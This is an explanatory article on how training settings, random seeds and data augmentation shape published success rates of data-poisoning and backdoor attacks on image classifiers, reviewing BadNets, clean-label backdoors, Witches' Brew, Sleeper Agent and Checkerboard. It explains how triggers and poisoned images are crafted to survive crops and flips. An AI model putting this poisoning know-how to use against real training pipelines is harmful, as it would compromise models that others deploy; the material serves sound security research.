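# How training settings and random seeds shape published backdoor attack results

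## How a backdoor result is produced and who chooses the training settings

A backdoor attack plants a hidden rule in a machine-learning model. The model handles ordinary inputs correctly, but when an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, it gives an output the attacker chose. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes an early example, a road-sign detector that mistakes stop signs with a small sticker on them for speed-limit signs.

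An attacker can plant the rule through data poisoning, which means altering part of the model's training data. Researchers usually judge such an attack by its attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. Because this rate is measured on a trained model, it depends on how that model was trained as well as on the attack.

### From poisoned images to a success rate

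CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Suppose an attacker takes 2,500 of the training images, pastes the same small patch on each, and changes their labels to "airplane". *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) gives a 3×3 white square in the bottom left-hand corner as a typical patch, which covers nine of the 1,024 pixels in a 32×32 image.

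The patch is the trigger, and airplane is the target class. The attacker has altered 5% of the training set, a share called the poisoning rate. This is a dirty-label attack because the patched cats and trucks now have wrong labels. In a clean-label attack, the attacker changes only the pixels and the labels stay correct.

Most researchers pick the images to poison at random from the whole training set, according to *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large benchmark of attacks and defenses. They don't all calculate the poisoning rate the same way. Gu and colleagues kept the original images and added patched copies, so adding 2,500 copies to 50,000 images would give a rate of 4.8% of the enlarged set. Dunnett and colleagues divide the number of poisoned images by the number of clean ones, so altering 2,500 of 50,000 images gives a rate of 5.3%.

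The victim is whoever trains a model on this data. Nothing in the training procedure refers to the patch. The network has to classify 47,500 untouched images and fit 2,500 patched ones, most of which do not look like airplanes. It can fit the patched images by treating the patch as evidence for "airplane".

The experimenter then measures two things. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the network classifies correctly; some papers call it benign or main-task accuracy. The attack success rate, which some papers call backdoor accuracy, is the share of test images that the network classifies as airplanes once the patch is pasted on them. The 1,000 test images that really show airplanes should be left out of this count. A network with no backdoor would label most of them "airplane" anyway, so including them would credit the attack with nearly ten percentage points it didn't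 cause. Papers can also differ in what they count as a success. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), who attacked face recognition in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, counted a prediction only if the model gave it a probability above 0.85, since a security system would require a confident match.

Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, ran the patch attack at 5% on a ResNet18, a widely used image-classification network. The network reached a clean accuracy of 94.7% when trained on clean data and 94.5% when trained on the poisoned data, so a victim who checked only the accuracy would have noticed little wrong. The attack success rate on the poisoned network was 100%.

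### What the trainer has to decide

Training settings are everything that the trainer fixes before a run begins. Papers often call the numerical ones hyperparameters. To see what they do, it helps to look at a single step of training. The network's output depends on millions of adjustable numbers, its weights. In each step the training program takes a small batch of images, computes a loss (a measure of how wrong the network's answers are), works out the gradient (the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest), and moves the weights the opposite way:

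new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss

This procedure is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and the learning rate, η, sets the size of each step. Lachnit and Karame (2025) note in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* that a high rate can make training unstable and a low one can keep it from reaching a good solution. A schedule changes the learning rate during training, usually by lowering it. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set, and the number of epochs is the length of training.

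The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into steps. The simplest is plain SGD. SGD with momentum mixes in a decaying average of past gradients, which speeds up movement where successive gradients agree. Adam, also common, adapts the step size for each weight separately. Weight decay adds a penalty on large weights, which pulls the weights slightly toward zero at each step. Augmentation randomly changes the training images each time they come up, typically by flipping them left to right or cropping them. A flip moves a corner patch to the other side of the image, and a crop may cut it off. Augmentation alone can defeat some attacks. The remaining settings are the batch size and the architecture (the network's design).

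Tajalli and colleagues trained for 200 epochs using SGD with momentum 0.9, weight decay of 0.0005 and batches of 100 images, and divided the learning rate by 10 at epochs 100 and 150. That comes to 500 steps per epoch and 100,000 steps in all. An average batch contains five patched images, and each patched image is used 200 times. A victim who stopped after 20 epochs would give the network a tenth of that exposure to the patch. The appendix that lists these settings omits the starting learning rate and refers readers to BackdoorBench for data processing, so a reader would have to look there for the augmentation.

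### What a seed controls

Training also needs random numbers, which a computer generates from a number called the seed. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, defines a training configuration as everything necessary for training except the seed. In ordinary CIFAR-10 training, the seed determines the starting weights, the order of the images, and the random flips and crops. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, also count as sources of randomness the sampling of the training data and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

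A backdoor experiment adds one more random choice, which images get the patch, and the same seed often controls this too. In a real attack, the attacker chooses which images to poison, and could choose them carefully, but cannot control the victim's starting weights or data order. An experimenter who changes one seed for everything varies both the choice of poisoned images and the randomness in the victim's training, and cannot tell which changed the result.

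Fixing the seeds makes a run repeatable only if everything else stays the same, as the review *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022) points out. Even then, some numerical noise can remain because a graphics processor may add numbers in a slightly different order each time. Bouthillier and colleagues measured this noise by training 200 times with every seed fixed.

The same recipe gives a different network when the seed changes, and for some attacks a very different success rate. A single-seed result comes from one training run, so it gives no estimate of how much the success rate varies between seeds. The 100% above is a single-seed result, since Tajalli and colleagues trained each of their main configurations once and checked a few with further seeds in an appendix.

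When researchers repeat a run, they report a mean followed by a ± figure, which can be either the standard deviation or the standard error. Suppose five seeds give success rates of 99, 98, 97, 96 and 60%, for a mean of 90%. The standard deviation, here about 17 points, describes how far single runs lie from the mean. The standard error describes how far the mean is likely to be from the mean of very many runs. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 16.8/√5, or 7.5 points. With 100 runs and the same scatter, the standard deviation would stay near 17 points and the standard error would fall below 2.

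A victim normally deploys one model, so the standard deviation better indicates what an attacker can count on. The standard error is the right quantity for comparing the averages of two attacks. A reader who mistakes a standard error for a standard deviation will think the attack is much more consistent than it is. Neither statistic shows that four runs in the invented example worked and one largely failed, so the reader also needs the five individual results.

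A large test set does not remove the need for more training runs. If one network assigns 90% of 9,000 patched test images to the target class, the binomial formula √(p(1−p)/n), which Bouthillier and colleagues use for test accuracy, gives an uncertainty of about 0.3 percentage points. That uncertainty applies only to that network, and a network trained with another seed could still assign just 60% of the images to the target class.

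### Who chooses the settings

The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) defines the threat model, meaning what an attacker is assumed to know and be able to do, mainly by how much control the attacker has over training. Most of the literature uses one of two attacker models.

A data-only attacker can alter nothing but the training data. Chen and colleagues assumed an especially weak one, who slips a small number of images into the training set without knowing the network's architecture or the rest of the data. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023) assumes a stronger attacker, who can read the clean data, poisons part of it and uploads the result for unsuspecting victims to download. This attacker still does not know the training procedure. Under either assumption, the victim chooses the learning rate,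 the number of epochs and every other training setting, for reasons unconnected with the patch. According to Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's *Mithridates* (2023), developers usually search for the settings that give the highest accuracy on held-out data, in an environment that the attacker does not control.

To test a data-only attack, however, researchers have to train the victim's model themselves, so each training setting they choose is an assumption about what a real victim would choose. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov write that the efficacy of many proposed attacks "heavily depends" on these settings.

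A training-controlling attacker also runs or alters the training and hands over the finished model. In *BadNets*, this attacker is an outside trainer. A user who lacks the computing power to train a network sends the trainer its architecture and gets back the weights. The trainer must keep that architecture but may otherwise do anything, including poisoning the data, changing the learning rate or batch size, and setting the weights by hand. The user tests the returned model on private held-out images and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough.

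In some of their digit-recognition experiments, Gu and colleagues had to change the step size and batch size before training would converge, and they remarked that this "falls within the attacker's capabilities". That is true under their threat model, so the tuned settings are part of the attack, and a reader has no reason to object as long as the clean accuracy would pass the user's test.

Dunnett and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Tajalli and colleagues have since classified *BadNets* as a data-poisoning attack, which is reasonable because its patch can work through the data alone. However, an attacker who only poisons the data cannot tune the training settings. A malicious trainer could legitimately pick the learning rate, but in a data-only test of the same patch, that choice is a guess about what the victim will use.

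In federated learning, many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. The attacker fully controls the training on some participants' machines but has no say over the honest participants' settings. Researchers have to choose the settings for both groups, and Lachnit and Karame object that researchers have chosen those of the honest participants ad hoc.

### Attacker-favorable settings

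Training settings are attacker-favorable if an attack succeeds more often under them than under the settings a victim would choose for accuracy. The term is a criticism only when the attacker can tamper with the training data but nothing else, and it is not a claim about the researchers' motives. Researchers often take settings from earlier papers to keep results comparable, and Tajalli and colleagues say that theirs follow related work.

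A reader can recognize such settings by asking whether a victim who wanted accuracy would have chosen differently. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) examined several well-known attacks this way and found that reported success often depended on particular and sometimes unrealistic choices of architecture and training procedure. They wrote that some of the networks were "unlikely to be employed by a realistic victim". They also noted that SGD with momentum is the dominant optimizer for image networks of this kind, and that augmentation with random flips and crops is standard practice. An image classification experiment that departs from these practices needs a reason, especially for augmentation, which is very easy for a victim to use.

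Clean accuracy is probably the most useful clue to whether a victim would have kept a paper's training settings. If a network trained on clean data with those settings is much less accurate than one trained with an ordinary recipe on the same data and architecture, the victim would have had reason to change the settings. The running example passes this test, since its clean network reached 94.7%, while Wu and colleagues list 93.65% for basic training of a close relative of ResNet18.

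Poor clean accuracy indicates that a victim would not want the training settings, but those settings could either hinder or help the attack, and only retraining under ordinary settings can show which. Two recipes may also have the same clean accuracy but differ in how readily the network learns the patch. A victim who looks only at accuracy might use either, so an experimenter would have to try both.

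Not all victims put accuracy first. Someone with little computing power may train briefly, or retrain only the last layers of a downloaded network. Researchers can legitimately study attacks on such a victim, provided they state that assumption and don't present the success rate as applying to everyone who trains on the poisoned data.

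## Four attacks retrained with data augmentation and SGD

In 2021, Schwarzschild and colleagues rebuilt four published poisoning attacks under conditions close to those of the original papers. The rebuilt attacks succeeded in 69% to 92% of trials. When the researchers changed the victim's training to use SGD, normalized images and ordinary data augmentation, the attacks succeeded in 1% to 51%. These figures are out of date, since the attacks are from 2018 and 2019 and researchers have since built others that survive augmentation. They still give a good idea of how much a success rate can depend on training settings.

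### The attacks and their original conditions

All four attacks leave the labels correct. Two of them, feature collision and convex polytope, have no trigger, so they are not backdoors in the usual sense. In these two attacks, the attacker picks one test image, the target image, and poisons the training data so that the network will misclassify the unmodified image.

Feature collision works on a network's features, the numbers it computes from an image just before the final layer turns them into a class. The attacker takes a base image b from the class that the network should wrongly output, and looks for an image x that minimizes

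‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here t is the target image and f gives the features. The first term pulls the features of x toward those of t, the second keeps x looking like b, and β sets the balance between them. A network that trains on x with b's label will tend to give the target that label too. The convex polytope attack uses several poisoned images and requires only that the target's features be a weighted average of theirs. Because the final layer is linear, if it puts all the poisoned images in one class, it must also put any weighted average of their features in that class.

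The other two attacks are backdoors. Pasting a patch on correctly labeled images does little by itself, because the network can classify them by their contents without using the patch. When Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, patched a quarter of the images in the target class, the attack exceeded 50% success for only one of the ten classes. The clean-label backdoor, which the same three researchers had introduced in 2018, therefore makes the images hard to classify before adding the patch. It uses an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the pixels computed to raise a network's error. In the hidden trigger backdoor, the patch appears only at test time, not in the training data. The attacker alters each training image so that its features resemble those of a patched image.

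Schwarzschild and colleagues rebuilt one main experiment from each original paper:

| Attack | Poisoned images | Victim's network | What the victim trains | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 50 in 50,000 | AlexNet variant, pre-trained on CIFAR-10 | All layers, 20 more epochs, Adam | 92% |
| Convex polytope | 5 in 500 | ResNet-18, pre-trained on CIFAR-10 | Last layer, 10 epochs, Adam | 88% |
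| Clean-label backdoor | 500 in 50,000 | Narrow ResNet | Whole network from scratch, 100 epochs, SGD | 86% |
| Hidden trigger backdoor | 800 in 50,000 | Another AlexNet variant, pre-trained on CIFAR-10 | Last layer, 20 epochs, SGD | 69% |

AlexNet is an older and simpler design than ResNet-18. The 2020 preprint of the study reported 59% for the hidden trigger backdoor. The final version uses 69% as the baseline for its changes, except in one appendix table that still uses 59%.

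Only the clean-label backdoor experiment trained the victim's network from scratch. In the other three, the attacker had the large advantage of crafting the poisoned images on the same network that the victim then retrained. The victim also retrained it on some or all of its original training data. The original papers called this transfer learning, but transfer learning means retraining a network on new data.

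### One image per trial

Each experiment consisted of 100 trials. In each, Schwarzschild and colleagues drew a target image, a base class and the base images at random, along with one of ten trained copies of the network. They crafted the poisoned images, trained the victim's network and checked whether it assigned the target image to the attacker's class. In the two backdoor attacks, the target image carried the patch.

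The 86% for the clean-label backdoor therefore means that the one chosen image changed class in 86 of 100 trials. An ordinary attack success rate is measured on many triggered images with a single network. The two rates should agree on average if the target images are a random sample, but the trials don't show how much the success rate varies between networks. The 86% could come from 86 networks with a perfect backdoor and 14 with none, or from 100 networks that each misclassify 86% of patched images.

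Schwarzschild and colleagues calculated standard errors with the binomial formula, using the number of trials as the sample size instead of the number of test images. When there were fewer than five successes or failures, they set the success rate in the formula to one half to be cautious. A result such as 1% ± 5 comes from that rule, so the 5 does not measure how much the runs differed.

This design covers more variation than the original experiments did. The feature-collision and convex-polytope papers ran 30 and 50 trials per experiment, always on the same pre-trained networks and with mostly or only one pair of classes. Those pairs did not inflate the success rates, though. When Schwarzschild and colleagues retested them, feature collision succeeded 80% of the time and convex polytope 83%, both below the rates for random pairs.

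### What each change did

The next table gives the success rates after each change to the baseline. In the column for small pixel changes, the attacker could alter each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. In the baselines, the limit was 16 for the two backdoors and 25.5 for convex polytope, and feature collision had no fixed limit.

| Attack | Baseline | Normalization, augmentation and SGD | ResNet-18 victim | Small pixel changes | Pre-training on CIFAR-100 |
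|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 51% | 4% | 7% | 16% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 12% | 88% | 80% | 100% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 1% | 80% | 10% | 2% |
| Hidden trigger backdoor | 69% | 11% | 18% | 59% | 25% |

Normalization rescales the pixel values to a standard range, and the augmentation was the usual random crops and flips. The old settings lowered the victim's accuracy considerably. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 87.1% without augmentation and 95.0% with it, so augmentation removed more than half of its errors. The AlexNet variant in the feature-collision baseline reached only 74.0%. Normalization, augmentation and SGD raised this to 85.9%, still well below ResNet-18. A victim who wanted accuracy would have changed both the training recipe and the network, so these baselines are attacker-favorable in the sense of the previous section.

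Which part of the recipe weakened the attacks is less clear. Feature collision's baseline had neither normalization nor augmentation, and the same seems to be true of the clean-label backdoor's. Both changes were made together for these attacks, so the drop in attack success can't be attributed to augmentation alone. Normalization alone probably didn't cause it, since it changed these networks' clean accuracy by less than half a point, but Schwarzschild and colleagues report no attack results with normalization alone. The comparison is cleaner for the hidden trigger backdoor, whose baseline already had normalization and SGD. The augmented networks used the same training schedule, so augmentation is the only listed difference between the 69% and 11% results.

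The evidence that SGD makes poisoning harder is mixed. With normalization, augmentation and Adam, feature collision succeeded in 42% of trials and convex polytope in 37%. With SGD instead of Adam, feature collision rose to 51%, a difference that could be due to chance with 100 trials, and convex polytope fell to 12%, a drop too large to be due to chance. Schwarzschild and colleagues write that networks trained with SGD are "significantly harder to poison", but only the convex polytope result supports this. Even that result is in some doubt, because their appendix lists no ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with Adam, and a reader cannot tell how they pre-trained the network in the Adam baseline.

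Schwarzschild and colleagues added the augmentation to pre-training, which uses only clean data in the three fine-tuning attacks. If they left the fine-tuning stage unchanged, as their description implies, they never cropped or flipped the poisoned images in those experiments. The attacks would then have weakened because augmentation produced a different network, perhaps one whose features separated the classes more firmly. Augmentation was applied to the poisoned images only in the clean-label backdoor attack, where the victim trains from scratch.

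The study has some errors. The main text gives convex polytope's success rate under normalization, augmentation and SGD as 19.09%, but the appendix gives 12%. A hundred pass-or-fail trials can only give whole percentages, so 19.09% must come from a different number of trials (21 successes in 110 would fit). Both figures are far below 88%. For feature collision, the appendix gives the fine-tuning learning rate as 0.001 × 0.5⁶ = 0.00015625, but the product is 0.000015625, a tenth of the printed value. The decimal is probably the mistake, because the formula matches the pre-training schedule, which halves a rate of 0.001 six times.

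### Architecture and real transfer learning

Changing the victim's network to ResNet-18, with everything else as in the baseline, cut the success rate of feature collision to nearly zero and that of the hidden trigger backdoor to 18%. The clean-label backdoor's rate fell from 86% to 80%, a difference within sampling error. Convex polytope's baseline already used ResNet-18. So only feature collision and the hidden trigger backdoor depended heavily on a weak or outdated network.

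The attacks' success also depended on knowing the victim's network. When the victim used a different architecture from the one used to craft the poisoned images, success rates fell to 4% for feature collision, 16% for convex polytope and 2% for the hidden trigger backdoor. The clean-label baseline already used different architectures for the attacker and the victim.

To test transfer learning realistically, Schwarzschild and colleagues took ResNet-18 networks pre-trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 other classes, and retrained them on CIFAR-10. Convex polytope succeeded in all 100 trials. The researchers write that the attacks designed for transfer learning did better in this more realistic setup, but this is true only compared with the ResNet-18 column. Feature collision's success rate rose from 4% to 16% and the hidden trigger backdoor's from 18% to 25%, both still far below their baselines.

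The 100% helps explain the 12% in the augmentation column. The CIFAR-100 networks had also trained with normalization, augmentation and SGD, so using an ordinary recipe in pre-training does not by itself stop convex polytope. A network pre-trained on CIFAR-10 with augmentation probably groups the target image so closely with its true class that five poisoned images cannot separate them. A network pre-trained on CIFAR-100 never learned to separate the CIFAR-10 classes, which may make the attack easier. Realistic settings can therefore help or hurt an attack, and experimenters have to test them to find out which.

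Some of the attacker's choices had equally large effects. When Schwarzschild and colleagues replaced the clean-label backdoor's patch with the hidden trigger backdoor's, shrunk to the same 3×3 size, the success rate fell from 86% to 2%. They also found that the poisoning rate is a poor guide to how hard an attack is without the number of images. When they kept the rate at 1% but enlarged the training set from 500 images to 50,000, convex polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while the clean-label backdoor's rose from about 6% to 92%.

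### Training from scratch on a common benchmark

These comparisons each modified a different baseline, so Schwarzschild and colleagues also set up a benchmark with the same conditions for every attack. In its hardest part, the victim trains from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images for 200 epochs, using SGD, normalization and augmentation. The attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8, and a backdoor may use any 5×5 patch.

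Averaged over ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and VGG11, feature collision succeeded in 1.3% of trials, convex polytope in 0.7% and the clean-label backdoor in 1.0%. The printed average for the hidden trigger backdoor is 2.67%, but its three rates of 0%, 4% and 1% average 1.67%. Even without an attack, a network with 95% accuracy will occasionally misclassify an image into the attacker's class, so rates this low are hard to distinguish from ordinary error.

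However, the benchmark does not isolate the effect of augmentation. For the clean-label backdoor, the smaller limit on pixel changes was enough on its own to cut success from 86% to 10%. That limit also applies to the patch, so the patch is nearly invisible in the training images. Feature collision and convex polytope were also unlikely to work here, because they were designed for fine-tuning, where the features barely change. In from-scratch training, the features keep changing, and those of the poisoned images no longer match the target's.

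A newer attack did much better under the same rules. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) introduced a clean-label attack on single images, again without a trigger, designed for victims who train from scratch. In the final version of the benchmark, it succeeded in 26% of trials on average, with 45% on ResNet-18, 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11. Geiping and colleagues' own run gave a similar average of 29.7%, which they raised to 40.7% by crafting the poisoned images on all three architectures at once. The benchmark's results are therefore evidence against four particular attacks, but do not show that ordinary training protects against clean-label poisoning.

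Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues set up an online leaderboard for new entries, but it lists only the six attacks from their own paper. For the benchmark's transfer-learning part, when the attacker knows the victim's network, the leaderboard lists feature collision at 22% and convex polytope at 33%, while the complete results in the paper's appendix list them at 16% and 24%.

### What crops and flips do to a patch

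Simple geometry explains much of the damage to the clean-label backdoor. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) used a common CIFAR-10 augmentation recipe, which flips each image left to right half the time, adds a four-pixel black border on every side, and cuts a random 32×32 window out of the 40×40 image. The window can start at nine positions horizontally and nine vertically, which makes 81 possible crops.

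For a 3×3 patch in the lower right corner, five of the nine horizontal crop positions keep the whole patch, two cut off part of it and two remove it. The same is true vertically. The patch therefore stays whole in 25 of the 81 crops (31%), disappears in 32 (40%) and is partly cut off in the rest. Even a whole patch has usually moved, and a flip puts it on the left side as a mirror image. The patch appears unmirrored and in its original position in one presentation out of 162.

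At test time, the attacker pastes the patch in the corner of an uncropped image. The network has to recognize a pattern that was often missing during training and that changed position when it was present. Convolutional networks tolerate only limited shifts. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021) describes experiments in which a slight change in a trigger's location or appearance sharply reduced the attack's success.

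A missing patch matters more in a clean-label attack than in a dirty-label one. When a crop removes the patch from a bird labeled "bird", the network trains on an ordinary, correctly labeled image. When a crop removes the patch from a truck labeled "airplane", the image is still mislabeled, and learning the patch from the copies that keep it is still the easiest way for the network to fit the wrong labels. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested no dirty-label attacks, and augmentation may not have the same effect on those.

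### The clean-label researchers had already tested augmentation

The clean-label backdoor's fall from 86% to 1% is consistent with what its inventors had already found. In 2019, Tsipras and colleagues compared training with and without augmentation, and found the one-corner trigger "essentially ineffective" with random flips, small crops and standardized pixel values. They had left augmentation out of their first experiments to avoid mixing several effects, and reported that this lowered clean accuracy from 92% to 87%.

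Tsipras and colleagues also changed the trigger by copying the pattern into all four corners and mirroring it so that a flip leaves the arrangement unchanged. Under the crops described above, any shift that cuts into the patches on one side leaves those on the opposite side whole, so at least one complete copy always survives. With this trigger, augmentation increased the attack's success. They suspected that augmentation makes the images harder to classify by their contents, so the network relies more on the trigger. The direct comparison covers only one target class, frogs, so the size of the increase may differ for other classes.

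They then tested a fainter four-corner trigger on all ten classes, using data augmentation in every test. The attack worked with at least 300 poisoned images, or 0.6% of the training set. Whenever the faint trigger succeeded more than 20% of the time, making it fully visible at test time raised the success rate to nearly 100%. This attacker knew the victim's architecture and training procedure, which an attacker who controls only the data usually can't count on, but the researchers found that a less informed attacker could still succeed.

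Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledged in their comparison of earlier experiments that the clean-label work had included augmentation, but the baseline they rebuilt was the one-corner version without augmentation. Their 1% result confirms what Tsipras and colleagues had reported about that trigger, but is not evidence against the four-corner trigger. The benchmark could not have tested the four-corner trigger, because patches in four corners do not fit into a 5×5 square.

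### Attacks crafted through augmentation

A more general remedy is to include the victim's augmentation in the calculation that produces the poisoned images. Geiping and colleagues did this in *Witches' Brew*, which is based on matching gradients. Let g be the gradient that would train the network to give the target image the attacker's label, and h the sum of the gradients from the poisoned images with their correct labels. The attacker adjusts the poisoned images to minimize

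1 − (g · h) / (‖g‖ ‖h‖)

This quantity is zero when the two gradients point the same way. Each ordinary training step on the poisoned images then also pushes the network toward misclassifying the target. To prepare for augmentation, Geiping and colleagues randomly shifted, cropped and sometimes flipped every poisoned image at each of 250 adjustment steps, and accounted for these operations when calculating the changes. The resulting perturbation works on average across the versions of the image that the victim's network will train on.

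Their test of this technique isolates the effect of augmentation better than the 2021 benchmark does. They chose ten target images and trained eight new networks for each. Without augmentation on either side, the attack succeeded every time. When only the victim used augmentation, success fell to 32.5%, with a standard error of 12 points. When the attacker also used augmentation to craft the poisoned images, success rose to 91.25%. Ten target images is a small sample, and the attacker knew the architecture, but the differences are far larger than the errors. An attack that fails against augmentation may therefore work if the attacker accounts for augmentation when crafting the poisoned images.

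*Sleeper Agent* adapts the method to backdoors. Souri and colleagues replaced the single target image with many patched images from one source class, so that the network learns to misclassify any patched image from that class. As in the hidden trigger backdoor, the training images contain no patch, so cropping can remove only part of a faint perturbation spread across the image. The attacker also poisons the images with the largest gradients, and retrains its own copy of the network four times while crafting the perturbations to account for how the poisoned data changes the network.

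The victim trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10, using SGD with flips and crops. The attack poisoned 1% of the images, changing pixel values by up to 16. The attack success rate was 85.3% and the clean accuracy 92.2%. As is usual, the success rate was measured over many patched images, but all of them came from the source class. With augmentation during crafting but without image selection and retraining, the success rate was only 34%.

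The attack's success rate also fell to 37% at the benchmark's pixel limit of 8. It was around 30% when the attacker crafted the images on one ResNet-18 and the victim used MobileNetV2 or VGG11. Crafting the images on several architectures raised the average to 54% for a victim whose architecture was not among them. Results also depended heavily on the classes. In 24 runs with random patches and random class pairs, the mean success rate was 82% with a standard error of 5.8 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 28 points.

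Souri and colleagues also tried mixup, a stronger augmentation that trains on blends of two images and their labels. The attack's success rate with mixup was 69.8%, but the standard error of nearly 11 points is too large to show a real drop from 85.3%.

In the same paper, they retested the two older backdoors against networks trained from scratch. The clean-label backdoor had an average success rate of 3.7% and the hidden trigger backdoor 4.1%, compared with 80.5% for *Sleeper Agent*. These results support the 2021 findings with a proper success rate, measured over 1,000 patched images. They are not fully independent, because Micah Goldblum and Tom Goldstein worked on both studies and the team reused the earlier code for the clean-label attack. The team also had to fade that attack's patch to meet the pixel limit.

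### Later work on augmentation

*Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers* (2022) similarly reports that rotation, resized crops and flips damage fixed triggers, while triggers that cover the whole image resist them. *INK* (2023), a study of backdoors that survive when one network is trained to copy another, compared several attacks under four image distortions. It attributes the resistance of two older attacks to the augmentations used in crafting them, but notes that other changes, such as random noise, can still weaken them considerably.

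Some victims now augment their training sets with pictures from image generators, which can give attackers another way to poison the data. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) studies an attacker who hides the trigger in those generated pictures. A victim who uses more of them also adds more data that could have been poisoned.

Clean-label attacks have advanced since the benchmark. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) add a faint checkerboard to the whole image, making neighboring pixels alternately slightly lighter and darker. They poisoned 20 CIFAR-10 images (0.04% of the training set) with pixel changes of up to 10 and reached an average success rate of 95.7% over five runs. The ResNet-18 victim model had a clean accuracy of 94.6%, close to what Schwarzschild and colleagues obtained with augmentation and well above the 87% they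 obtained without it.

The checkerboard pattern is well suited to crops and flips. Shifting it by one pixel or flipping a 32-pixel-wide image swaps the light and dark squares, and shifting it by two pixels restores it. Crops and flips therefore produce only two versions of the pattern. Even the most extreme crop in the common recipe leaves the pattern on 28×28 pixels, or 77% of the 32×32 image, so the network always has most of the trigger to learn from.

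In the same comparison, the clean-label backdoor of Tsipras and colleagues reached 0.57% and *Sleeper Agent* 0.70%. These figures cannot confirm the 2021 results or overturn the 85% for *Sleeper Agent*, because both earlier studies allowed 500 poisoned images, whereas Yang and colleagues allowed 20. Architecture also matters. With 20 poisoned images, the checkerboard succeeded 98.8% of the time on DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, but 35.8% on ViT-Small, a transformer that reached only 83.8% clean accuracy when trained from scratch on such a small dataset.

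## How weight decay, learning rate and training length affect the learning of a trigger

Weight decay, the learning rate and the number of epochs affect how much a network learns from the few training images that carry the trigger. Unlike random crops and flips, they do not change the images themselves. Simple arithmetic suggests that strong weight decay, a low learning rate and short training should all weaken a backdoor. Experiments support this for weight decay in simple classifiers. There is less evidence for deep networks, and some work on learning rates suggests the opposite.

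### A toy model with one weight

The following is a toy model and does not describe a real network. Suppose a single weight w measures how strongly the model connects the trigger with the target class. At w = 0 there is no connection, and at w = 1 the model fits the poisoned samples perfectly. These samples make up a share p of the training set, and weight decay adds a penalty of strength λ. Training then minimizes

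p(w − 1)² + λw²

The first term is the loss on the poisoned samples and the second is the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = p / (p + λ)

If the attacker poisons 1% of the data, w is 0.95 at λ = 0.0005, 0.50 at λ = 0.01 and 0.09 at λ = 0.1. The penalty starts to matter when it is about as large as the poisoning rate. A feature that appears in every training image has p = 1, so its weight is still 0.91 at λ = 0.1. Strong weight decay can therefore nearly erase a rare feature while hardly affecting common ones, so a model might keep its clean accuracy without learning the trigger.

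That solution is where training ends if it runs long enough. To see how the model gets there, start w at zero, drop the penalty and take steps of gradient descent with learning rate η. Each step closes a fraction 2ηp of the remaining gap between w and 1, so after t steps

w = 1 − (1 − 2ηp)^t

With a poisoning rate of p = 0.01 and a learning rate of η = 0.1, w reaches 0.18 after 100 steps and 0.86 after 1,000. When the steps are this small, doubling the learning rate has almost the same effect as doubling the number of steps. The poisoning rate and the number of steps affect w through their product, which is proportional to the number of poisoned samples the model has trained on.

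Weight decay has little effect in a short run. With λ = 0.01, w reaches 0.17 after 100 steps, compared with 0.18 without weight decay, but after 1,000 steps it reaches only 0.49, compared with 0.86. An experimenter who compared weight-decay values only in very short runs could wrongly conclude that they make no difference.

Unlike the toy model, a real network has no single weight for the trigger, and the values of λ above are not comparable to a real optimizer's weight-decay setting. The toy model also leaves out the competing evidence in a dirty-label attack, where the rest of the image is evidence for a different class and the trigger has to outweigh it. Finally, the attack success rate can jump while w changes only slightly, because a prediction flips as soon as the target class gets the highest score.

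The toy model's most serious omission is that large learning rates regularize deep networks, meaning they discourage a network from fitting its training data in overly complicated ways. In the toy model, a higher learning rate only makes the model learn the trigger sooner. In a deep network, it can also change which features the network ends up using, so its effect may even be the opposite of what the toy model predicts.

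### Backdoor learning curves

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor learning curves*, studied some classifiers that are fairly close to the toy. They gave the poisoned samples an adjustable weight β and trained each classifier to minimize

loss on clean samples + β × loss on poisoned samples + λ × penalty on large weights

At β = 0 the classifier trains without the poisoned samples, and at β = 1 it trains on them as usual. For each β, Cinà and colleagues measured the loss on triggered test samples, with the attacker's class as the correct label. The backdoor learning curve plots this loss against β. A steep drop near β = 0 means the classifier learns the trigger even when the poisoned samples have very little weight in training. The idea dates from an earlier version of the paper, *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021).

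In the toy model, adding β changes the solution to w = βp / (βp + λ). With 1% poisoning (p = 0.01), w reaches one half at β = 0.05 if λ is 0.0005, but only at β = 1 if λ is 0.01.

Cinà and colleagues summarize the curve by its slope at β = 0, which they can calculate without retraining:

dL/dβ = −g_test · H⁻¹ · g_poison

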